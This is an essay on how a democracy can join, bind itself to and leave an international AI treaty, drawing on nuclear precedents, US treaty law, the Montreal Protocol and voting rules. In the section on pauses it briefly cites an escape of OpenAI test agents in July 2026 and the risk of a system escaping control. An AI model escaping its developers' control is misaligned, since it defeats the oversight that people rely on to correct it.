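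After 1945 the United States promoted international law widely, even where it refused to be bound. Its government now rejects common rules for AI and promotes American technology instead. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that AI governance "must be local". According to New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026), he used the same speech to announce several ways to spread American AI, including packages that would combine partner countries' leading companies with American systems, new financing, a corps of technical volunteers and an initiative on standards for AI agents.

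Exports can spread rules. A ministry in Nairobi that uses an American company's AI model accepts the company's decisions about what the model will refuse to do, and the ministry's engineers may adopt American technical standards. But these rules would spread through the product rather than through an international body, and most would come from companies. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so an international body would have no such American statute to spread.

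This could change with the next president. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted that the United States took a different position at the Security Council in September 2025 from the one it had promoted there less than a year earlier. Even under President Trump, the US Treasury secretary attended the meeting that produced the Paris Call, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), although the United States did not sign.

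Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had previously announced. President Xi presented it as an answer to the global South. UN secretary-general António Guterres attended and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi also promised 5,000 AI training places over five years.

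Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its design, shortly before the signing, with fourteen other instruments and institutions. They gave each up to one point for its emphasis on each of five themes, and calculated:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU AI Act −2. The formula treats safety and development as conflicting, so the scores exaggerate the distance between the camps. The study is more convincing on membership. WAICO was open to any sovereign state, whatever its political system, and no other established multilateral body combined that rule with a focus on development.

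If WAICO is a vehicle, it is mainly one for China's long-standing position that each government should decide for itself. That position would not require Indonesia or Brazil to copy Chinese AI law. The vehicle account also supposes that a national majority chose the position in a free election, which did not happen in China.

The European Union is a closer match. Its elected institutions have passed a detailed law on frontier AI that applies to foreign companies selling in Europe, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Nordic call. But although the EU has the law and a large market, it depends on others for much of the technology, whereas the United States in 1945 had the law, the money and the most advanced technology. In December 2026 von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according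 to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

The other governments that signed the Nordic call do not obviously form a bloc with a law to export. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists three of them, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, as founders of WAICO. Some poorer countries would be suspicious of rules from any of the leading powers. In the Security Council's 2025 debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria said that Africa must not become a "lab rat" for new technologies.

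Most of these governments could be harmed by decisions that foreign companies make, and they want a say in those decisions. This resembles the former colonies' campaign in the General Assembly after 1960 more than it resembles Europe restraining its voters or America exporting its laws. That campaign is also a warning, because the former colonies had a majority of states but could not impose economic rules on the rich countries that voted against them.

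### The Baruch Plan

Nuclear weapons offer the closest test of both accounts because governments tried two very different ways of controlling them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The analogy needs care. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cites many precedents but notes that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a plan, not that it will work.

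In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its representative, Bernard Baruch, offered to give them up under a system of international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb material. The authority would license and inspect other nuclear activities, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives.

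Ownership by the Authority was meant to make inspection easier. Inspectors would not have to work out whether a government's plutonium plant was secretly supplying a weapons programme, because the existence of any plant not run by the Authority would itself be a violation. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless activities was "not hard and fast", and wanted it kept under constant review. An AI agency that could change its own compute threshold would have a similar power to redraw the line.

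The plan built on a government committee's March report, which drew on the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. According to a US government history published by OSTI, that report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on adding it. He listed offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and wanted punishment to be swift and certain. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment, so Baruch demanded that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

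He argued that there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. But Time reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", and later observed that a country willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse the punishment too.

The Soviet Union replied five days after Baruch's speech with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Baruch's plan would have the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working, while the Soviet plan would have it disarm without an effective system to catch cheats. Moscow later offered to let the ban and the controls start together, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, but the two sides never agreed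 on the details.

On 30 December the UN commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Soviet delegate objected that abolishing the veto violated the Charter. The vote also showed that Moscow could expect to be outvoted if a majority decided on penalties. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

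The veto clause was probably not decisive. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive, quotes Andrei Gromyko, who represented the Soviet Union in the talks. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up America's. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They find that the American government had also lost hope in the plan by mid-1946.

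The campaign group ControlAI concludes from this that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when it would be best for humanity. That is true, but the Soviet complaint was more specific. The plan would have frozen Soviet weapons research while the United States kept its bombs and knowledge for an unspecified period. Benjamin Boudreaux and his co-authors, whom Hatz discusses, conclude that a rival will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. A freeze on frontier training would raise the same problem while American companies are ahead.

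On paper, the Baruch Plan fits half of the constraint account. It would have severely restrained sovereignty by putting American and Soviet nuclear plants under an authority above both governments. But Baruch didn't present it as a restraint on majorities. He told the delegates that "the governments belong to the peoples" and that the peoples wanted enforceable international law.

The vehicle account explains how the plan looked from Moscow. That same summer, Congress gave a federal commission exclusive ownership of bomb material in the United States, and Baruch's Authority would have applied a similar model to the world. This comparison is an inference, and it is imperfect because the Authority would also have taken control away from the American commission. In Rubenfeld's account, America promoted law for other people, but this plan would eventually have bound everyone.

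### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The system that governments eventually built binds the strongest states much less. The IAEA began work in 1957, and the NPT took effect in 1970, a quarter of a century after Hiroshima. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

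The other members renounce nuclear weapons. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty exempts the five from inspections, but each has voluntarily opened some civilian sites to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

IAEA inspectors work largely like auditors. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. It should have 210 kg left. If the inspectors measure 201 kg, 9 kg are missing, which is more than the 8 kg that the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb. They then have to find out whether someone diverted the material or measured it badly. In a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a measuring error of just 1% would equal ten bombs' worth, so the agency also uses seals, cameras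 and surprise visits.

An audit of declared material can't detect a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a bomb at sites it had never declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access. Each country has to accept the protocol separately, and some still haven't. The NPT is very hard to amend, and no amendment binds a country that hasn't ratified it. These consent requirements leave little room for the drift that critics of international bodies fear most, but they also make the system slow to adapt.

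Enforcement has a mixed record. The IAEA's board found North Korea in breach in 1993 and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. But most other members have kept their promise, including many that could have built weapons.

The vehicle account fits the NPT fairly well, because the treaty's main drafters asked most countries to renounce weapons they kept themselves. But it needs one large correction. The main drafters were two enemies, the United States and the Soviet Union, which put forward identical drafts in August 1967. They were spreading a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, not a law that an American majority had already chosen for itself.

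For a few members, the constraint account fits better. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites in 1991, after both had returned from military to civilian rule, and later joined the NPT. South Africa is a more troubling case because its white minority government dismantled six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, three years before the first election in which all South Africans could vote. President F. W. de Klerk said the bombs had lost their purpose as the Cold War ended. Some observers suspect his government also didn't want a Black majority to inherit them. If they are right, the treaty bound a national majority before it had ever voted, although the treaty served the rest of the world and the new government kept to it.

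### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An exemption for the leading powers would do more damage in an AI treaty than it did in the NPT. The nuclear exemption was tolerable partly because the treaty's main purpose was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. With AI, much of the concern is about what the leading powers themselves will build next.

The nuclear powers also had a natural point at which to stop building weapons. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities even after a surprise attack, more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious equivalent in AI, where a better system may always be worth having. According to Boudreaux and his co-authors, the NPT became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers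 share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

Inspection would be easier for AI in one way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods that a nuclear programme needs, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Like Trager, he would use this concentration to keep advanced chips from countries without certified safety rules. He acknowledges that the idea depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. If better methods let developers do the same work with far fewer, controlling the chip supply would be much less effective.

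An AI inspector could count chips much as the IAEA weighs plutonium, but this method wouldn't work for trained models. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, while a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Peaceful and dangerous uses are also much harder to separate in AI. Inspectors can usually tell whether a country is building a power station or a bomb, but a model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's network in order to repair them can also find them for an attacker.

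Politics might still lead to something like the NPT for AI. In a proposal that Hatz describes, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals could deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's AI facilities. If Washington and Beijing came to feel equally vulnerable, they might find it easier to agree on keeping powerful AI from everyone else than on limiting themselves. The middle powers that signed the Nordic call would then get an international body with real inspections, but it would inspect them.

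## Can a national majority bind itself and still take the decision back?

Defenders of treaties answer the countermajoritarian objection by arguing that elected representatives approved the treaty, so it is a majority's own decision. A tax passed by last year's parliament is democratic in the same way, but this year's parliament can repeal the tax on its own, while it can't rewrite a treaty without the other parties. Rubenfeld's complaint that a people who freely give up self-government have still lost it is strongest where later voters can't get it back. The defenders' reply is therefore weaker the harder it is for those voters to change the treaty or leave it.

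### Three American routes into an agreement

The US Constitution lets a president make a treaty if two thirds of the senators present agree, which means 67 if all 100 vote. This threshold is high, but it is a poor measure of what a national majority wants because every state has two senators regardless of population. The 34 senators from the 17 least populous states represent about 7% of Americans and could block any treaty. In theory, the 68 senators from the 34 least populous states could approve one while representing about a third of Americans.

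Congress can also approve an agreement by an ordinary majority in each house. The United States joined the World Health Organization (WHO) this way in 1948 and NAFTA in 1993. The Senate approved NAFTA by 61 votes to 38. The UN disability convention got the same count in 2012 but failed because it had taken the treaty route. Congress has also used the two-house route for arms control, approving a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers in 1972. This route looks like the more democratic choice for an AI agreement, since seats in the House of Representatives roughly follow population and the same majorities can pass the law that makes companies comply.

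A president can also make an executive agreement alone, relying on existing law or on the powers of the office. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change this way in 2016. Donald Trump withdrew the country in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal again a week after returning to office. The second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025). The United States and China could conclude an executive agreement on AI within weeks, but China would have to expect it to end when the president left office. The agreement also couldn't stop an American company from training a model unless a statute already gave the government that power.

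### What a treaty does in an American court

In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling 51 Mexican nationals of their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, who was on death row for murder.

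In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas. A treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or the treaty itself conveys that it is "self-executing" and the Senate approved it on that basis. UN members promise in the Charter to comply with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise that Congress and the president would act later, and held that the president couldn't turn those decisions into domestic law alone because Congress makes the laws. Texas executed Medellín that August. The United States still owed Mexico the review, but no American judge would order it.

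In the United States, a later statute overrides even a treaty that has domestic force. After the International Court of Justice found American support for Nicaragua's rebels illegal in 1986, Congress kept funding the rebels, and a group of Americans sued under the UN Charter. A federal appeals court rejected their Charter claim in 1988 on the ground that the later statute prevailed. Simple majorities in both houses, with the president's signature, can therefore override at home a treaty that 67 senators approved. The United States still has a duty to the other countries until it leaves the treaty, and they can retaliate in the meantime.

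Not every democracy keeps this power. The Dutch constitution forbids applying a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. If an AI treaty contained such a provision, a Dutch majority that changed its mind would have to leave the treaty, while an American majority could override the provision domestically by passing a new statute.

### Rules that change after ratification

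A country's approval of a treaty is weakest as a defence against the democratic objection when other governments can change the rules afterwards. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Article 2*, in the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, lets members tighten the limits on any substance already listed. They must first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough. That vote must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The new limit binds every member, normally six months after formal notice.

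Suppose 150 governments vote on a tighter limit under the Montreal Protocol, 110 from developing countries and 40 from developed ones. The limit needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing group and 21 from the developed group. It would bind the other 19 developed countries even if they all voted against it. A country can leave the Protocol, but only on a year's notice, so in theory it could spend six months under a rule it had rejected. In practice, members have settled these changes by consensus. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records, for instance, that a set of changes agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound all members.

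Members can't use this vote to add a new chemical. That requires a separate amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The original voting rule gave large producers and users more power. An earlier text from UNEP shows that the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. A similar rule based on computing power would let the United States veto any new limit, since it has over 70% of the world's AI computing power on Trager's and Parrack's figures. The Montreal Protocol's present rule would not give it that veto.

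### The pesticide case

An American court considered the Protocol's later decisions in a dispute about methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil. The Protocol's members had agreed that developed countries would stop making methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that members accepted as critical. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes could be newly made, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

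The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote rules that permitted the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the members' decisions also required the EPA to use up stocks first and keep them for critical users. The stockpile was apparently at least as large as the year's allowance, though the EPA wouldn't disclose its size. The group's expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 cases of skin cancer.

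The group lost. Judge Randolph (2006), writing for the court in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, held that the members' later decisions were political commitments, which federal courts don't enforce. He reasoned that if they were law, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. He gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, no one would think American law had changed.

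This ruling is narrower than people who fear world government sometimes think. The court interpreted a statute so as to avoid deciding the constitutional question. Both sides also agreed that these decisions were not the formal "adjustments" that members can pass by a two-thirds vote. The Clean Air Act expressly counts adjustments as part of the Protocol, so Congress had accepted limits it hadn't yet seen. Congress was warier about methyl bromide, ordering a phase-out no stricter than the Protocol's schedule as of 21 October 1998.

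The phrase "political commitment" can also be challenged, and Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) was sceptical of the court's reasoning about delegation. The Medellín case shows that a decision can bind a government under international law even though its own courts don't enforce it.

### When an AI body moves the threshold

Suppose an AI treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and its members later vote to lower the limit to 10²⁵. An American company is planning a run of 5 × 10²⁵. Whether it can go ahead under American law depends on what Congress wrote when the United States joined.

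If the statute adopts the treaty's limit "as changed from time to time", the regulator must forbid the run. The company would probably sue, arguing that Congress can't give foreign governments the power to make American law, and the outcome would be uncertain. If the statute fixes the limit at 10²⁶, the run is legal in the United States but puts the country in breach of the treaty. If Congress passed no statute and the treaty isn't self-executing, no court will enforce even the original limit.

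A fixed limit protects American voters from drift, but it also lets Congress break the country's promise by doing nothing, which is easier than acting. Other governments would know this and might hesitate to rely on American compliance.

A treaty could compromise between giving new limits automatic effect and giving them none. It could state a range, say from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, within which members may move the limit, so that legislators know the strictest rule they are accepting. A new limit could apply at once but lapse after six months unless Congress approves it. Or each government could have a right to refuse a change within a set period. WHO members have this right over amendments to the rules on disease outbreaks, and the United States used it in July 2025. A right of refusal is the most democratic of these options for each country, but it would let a leading AI power reject the limits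 that mattered most.

### The Lisbon judgment

The German Federal Constitutional Court's Lisbon judgment (*Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009*, 2009) is the leading European ruling on how far a democracy may transfer power. The Lisbon Treaty reorganised the EU and gave it new powers. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had approved the treaty by 515 votes to 58, and several members who voted against it went to court.

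The judges upheld the treaty but blocked ratification until parliament passed laws giving itself a stronger say. Some clauses allowed EU governments to change the treaty's rules later without a new ratification, and the judges held that the German government couldn't agree to such a change without parliament's approval. Parliament passed the laws in September, and Germany ratified the treaty that month.

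The reasoning sets conditions for delegation. The member states remain "masters of the Treaties". They may give an institution defined powers, but not open-ended ones, and never the power to extend its own powers. A transfer must in principle be revocable, so neither the EU nor the other members may prevent a country from leaving. Some subjects need particular protection because voters argue about them at home: criminal law, the police and the army, taxes and spending, social policy, and matters such as schools and religion. No outside body may send German soldiers into action without the Bundestag's consent.

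The court was applying the German constitution's rules on the EU, so extending its conditions to a global AI body is an inference. The conditions would probably allow the body to move a compute limit within a stated range, but probably not to decide that the treaty also covered university research, which its original text never mentioned. MIRI's "protective actions" would conflict with the rule about soldiers, because an international council couldn't commit German forces to destroy a data centre.

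The judgment is itself countermajoritarian, since eight judges stopped a measure that nearly nine tenths of the voting members had approved. Their defence is that they forced a parliament to keep powers it was giving away, which protects later majorities from the present one. The drawback of demanding precision is that an institution will develop in ways its founders can't fully foresee, as the judges accepted, and with AI those developments may come much faster than parliaments can respond to them.

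### Leaving

A right to leave is the simplest way for voters to take a decision back, and the rules vary a good deal.

| Commitment | Rule for leaving | Recent use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months' notice, with reasons | North Korea, 2003 |
| European Union | Two years after notice, unless the sides agree otherwise | Britain, 2017–2020 |
| Paris Agreement | One year's notice | United States, 2020 and 2026 |
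| UN climate convention | One year's notice | United States, due to leave in February 2027 |
| WHO | None in its constitution; the US reserved its own right | United States, 2026, disputed |

North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little a short notice period can delay a state's exit. North Korea gave notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that only that one day of notice remained.

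Britain's exit from the EU shows that voters can reverse a very deep commitment, though slowly and with difficulty. They chose to leave in June 2016, and the country left three years and seven months later, after two general elections and three extensions of the deadline. Much of the delay came from disagreement inside Britain about what should replace membership. A country leaving an AI treaty would have less to negotiate, since it wouldn't have to separate itself from decades of shared law.

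The American withdrawals are hard to count because not all of them ended a membership. On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN system and 31 within it, as set out in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). For the UN bodies, "withdrawal" meant ending participation or funding as far as the law allows, and several of them, such as the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, have no members. The most important item was the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. Leaving it took a separate notice, which the government gave on 27 February. The United Nations (2026) therefore lists the United States as leaving on 27 February 2027, and until then it remains a party.

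Whether the United States has left the WHO is disputed. The organisation's constitution has no exit clause. But when Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country paid what it owed for the current year (the resolution is quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO*). The notice period ended in January 2026 with about $260 million unpaid, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May*. Lawyers disagree about whether the country must pay before it can leave or can leave and still owe the money, as Just Security discusses. In May the other members agreed to suspend American voting rights from 2027 if the arrears remain, which implies that they still regard the country as a member. Bosi's *Can the US Leave the WHO* notes that the organisation has tended to treat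 departed states as inactive members. The lack of an exit clause has led to a dispute over money and status, but it hasn't kept American officials taking part.

The United States continued to disengage in September, when it left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which it had joined in 2000. It was also considering further withdrawals, according to the Associated Press' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The United States signed the Council's AI convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, so abandoning the convention would be easier than ending 26 years of membership in the anti-corruption group.

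### Who gets to leave?

The Senate approved the UN climate convention unanimously, as Friedman recalls in *The United States officially leaves the Paris Climate Agreement*, but a single president gave notice to leave it. The Constitution describes how to make treaties but not how to end them. When senators challenged Jimmy Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, considers the climate withdrawal unlawful but thinks the next president could rejoin. Resources' *America’s Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action* warns that this exit may last. It is unsettled whether a new president could rejoin using the Senate's 1992 vote or would need 67 senators again.

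An exit clause therefore answers the countermajoritarian objection only if the majority controls the exit. A president may win an election on prices and immigration and then leave a treaty that most voters support. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding any president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. An AI agreement could carry a similar condition, preferably one that lets simple majorities in both houses decide. No court has ruled on whether such a law can bind a president. If it can, the condition would make the commitment both more democratic and more reliable.

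### The price of an easy exit

The easier it is for a country to leave an agreement, the less other countries can usually rely on its promise to stay. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 10% chance each year that the United States will withdraw from an agreement to slow AI development. The chance that it remains a member for five years is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds confidence that made pacing worthwhile in the assurance game. If the yearly chance of withdrawal fell to 5%, the chance of remaining would be about 77%, which is above that threshold.

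This overstates the danger. A country that gives notice before leaving does much less harm than one that cheats, because the other side can lift its own limits too, if it has enough time. If a paused AI programme needs six months to return to full speed and the treaty requires three months' notice, the country that leaves may gain a three-month head start. With a year's notice it gains none, as long as it keeps to the limits and admits inspectors until the year ends.

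A notice period is tolerable for voters if a newly elected government can complete it well within its own term. A year is easily short enough, but the Energy Charter Treaty's 20 years of continuing protection for investors is too long. For AI, a period close to the twelve months in MIRI's proposal seems about right, though the proposal's lasting limits on countries that leave would deprive voters of most of the benefit of leaving.

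A lawful exit also gives a government that wants to race an alternative to cheating with a hidden computing cluster, which is much harder to detect than a public notice of withdrawal. No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement, which suggests that a treaty can survive one departure. An AI agreement would be more vulnerable, because two countries have most of the computing power and either one's departure would remove the other's main reason to stay.

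### Can voters undo a pause?

Supporters of binding limits often argue that governments could lift an international body's mistaken pause on AI development the next year, but no later vote could recall a system that had escaped control or a published model that helps people make biological weapons. On this view, a national majority that insists on going ahead may bind its successors more tightly than any treaty, because they could not reverse its decision.

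The usual answer is that delay also does permanent harm, such as the deaths of patients during it. A company that loses its best researchers may not recover, and a rival that ignored the pause might keep its lead permanently. A pause can also continue after the reasons for it are gone, because the officials who run it and the firms it protects from competition gain an interest in keeping it.

These losses grow with time, while a catastrophe could remove every later choice at once, so the argument for a short pause is stronger than the argument for a long one. In the earlier calculation, a year's delay had to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. Suppose the chance starts at 10% and each year of safety research halves it. The first year lowers it by 5 points, the second by 2.5 and the third by only 1.25. On these invented numbers, governments should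 wait two years and then proceed.

The argument also applies more strongly to some decisions than to others. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall them. A company that runs the model only on its own computers can usually withdraw it within hours. An international body therefore has a better claim to block the publication of a dangerous model than to block a service that a national regulator could quickly switch off. Training lies between the two. Most training runs do no lasting harm, but a thief can steal a finished model, and the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 showed that problems can start before release.

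### Expiry dates and emergency orders

If limits deserve support only while they reduce the danger enough, they should end unless a majority renews them. A sunset clause does this by setting an expiry date. Supporters then need enough votes to stay, instead of opponents needing enough votes to leave.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a sunset clause that required a decision on extending it after 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely without a vote. Countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament by the five members that had them. Repeated renewals would have preserved that leverage, but one failed conference could have ended the treaty.

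A known end date also tempts each side to start racing before the agreement ends, because in the last months neither has much future cooperation to lose. If each expects this of the other, the agreement may weaken long before it expires. Governments can reduce the problem by voting on renewal well ahead. For example, they could decide in year three whether a five-year treaty will continue, which would give each side two years' warning.

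Renewal votes protect voters only if the power expires when no vote is held. A 1976 American law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each national emergency a president has declared. For decades Congress mostly ignored this duty, and emergencies continued by default. The one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 40 years later. Requiring two thirds of the Senate to renew a treaty would make it too easy to end, because 34 senators could block renewal even if most of the country wanted the treaty. Simple majorities in both houses are a better rule.

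An AI body might also need to act within days, which no legislature can do reliably. The case for an emergency power is good if the body can only order a halt, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume later. The main loss is computing time. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would cost about $144 million. That is a lot of money to lose to a false alarm, but a government or the body's members could compensate the company.

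But the order has to expire by itself. In 1990 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and the general trade embargo lasted until 2003. An emergency halt could instead lapse after 30 days unless a large majority of member governments extended it, and after 90 days unless the legislature of the country concerned agreed. If that legislature refused, the halt would end, though the other members could still use whatever trade penalties the treaty allowed.

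## Could the international body itself be made democratic?

Exit clauses and expiry dates help a country escape an international body's decisions, but they give nobody a say in them. Voting rules and seats for ordinary citizens could give people a say. Robert Dahl doubted that such reforms could ever make an international organisation democratic. Other theorists reply that a body may have the right to make rules even if it is much less democratic than a good parliament.

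### Legitimacy without elections

Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right, which includes the right to penalize disobedience. An institution can be legitimate in one sense but not the other.

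Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that a body is legitimate simply because states consented to it. Dictatorships consent on behalf of people they don't represent, and poor countries often have little choice. One of their examples is the trade round that created the WTO. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old trade agreement, so a country that refused the new one would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. But Buchanan and Keohane also think it unrealistic to hold a global body to the democratic standards of a national government.

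Their own standard requires the continuing consent of democratic states, which might have to reaffirm the founding treaty from time to time. The body must also:

- respect the least controversial human rights;
- provide benefits that states could not get without it, and do so about as well as any feasible alternative;
- follow its own procedures and pursue the goals it announces;
- publish enough information for outsiders to judge it, and let them challenge the terms on which it answers for its actions.

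An AI body could meet this standard without a world election. It would have to publish its thresholds with the evidence for them and explain every halt. Some evidence, such as the details of a biological weapons test, would be too dangerous to publish, so the body might show it to vetted experts nominated by its critics. It would lose legitimacy if it repeatedly let a powerful member's laboratory ignore the rules. Since the United States is a democracy that refuses to consent, the body couldn't claim a right to rule Americans merely because many other countries had joined.

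Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists at Stockholm University, set a stricter standard in "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022). They think people too often judge AI governance by its results alone. In their view, legitimacy requires at least that people take part as equals in making the rules that govern them. Experts may still apply those rules, but their power has to come from a democratic decision. An AI agency could therefore measure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but not decide on its own how much risk humanity should accept.

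No global body meets that standard today, and one that included China would have members whose citizens can't choose their government. But the companies that now set the pace of AI don't meet the standard either, so a global body's failure to meet it is a poor reason to leave the decisions with them. The standard is still a good guide to reforming an international body.

### Five members vote on a pause

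Voting rules decide whose agreement a body needs. Suppose an AI body has five members, A to E, and C, D and E want a six-month pause on the largest training runs.

| Member | Share of population | Share of computing power | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 70% | Against |
| B | 17% | 15% | Against |
| C | 18% | 3% | For |
| D | 6% | 7% | For |
| E | 55% | 5% | For |

The population shares are close to those of the United States, China, India, the EU and the rest of the world. The computing shares are invented but plausible. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%.

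| Rule | Result | Whom it protects | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of members | Passes, 3 to 2 | Small members | People in large members, since one person in D counts as much as nine in E |
| Majority by population | Passes, 79 to 21 | People in large members | Everyone outside E, which can win any vote alone |
| Majority by computing power | Fails, 15 to 85 | Members that would have to stop training | Everyone outside A, which can win any vote alone |
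| Majorities of both members and computing power | Fails on computing power | A, which nobody can outvote | The 79% who live in C, D and E |

Both kinds of weighting give one member complete control. To avoid this, countries in a world assembly could have votes in proportion to the square root of their populations, as the British mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946. In an electorate of n people who vote independently, the chance that one person's vote decides the result shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a country's weight should grow as √n. E would then have 37% of the votes instead of 55%, and the pause would pass by 70 to 30 with no member in sole control.

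A practical defence of requiring majorities of both members and computing power is that it gives A a veto, which keeps the body from making rules it can't enforce. If A ignored the pause, 70% of the world's computing power would keep running, and the pause would cover just 15% if only its supporters observed it. But the veto also lets the member that creates most of the danger decide whether anyone may limit that danger.

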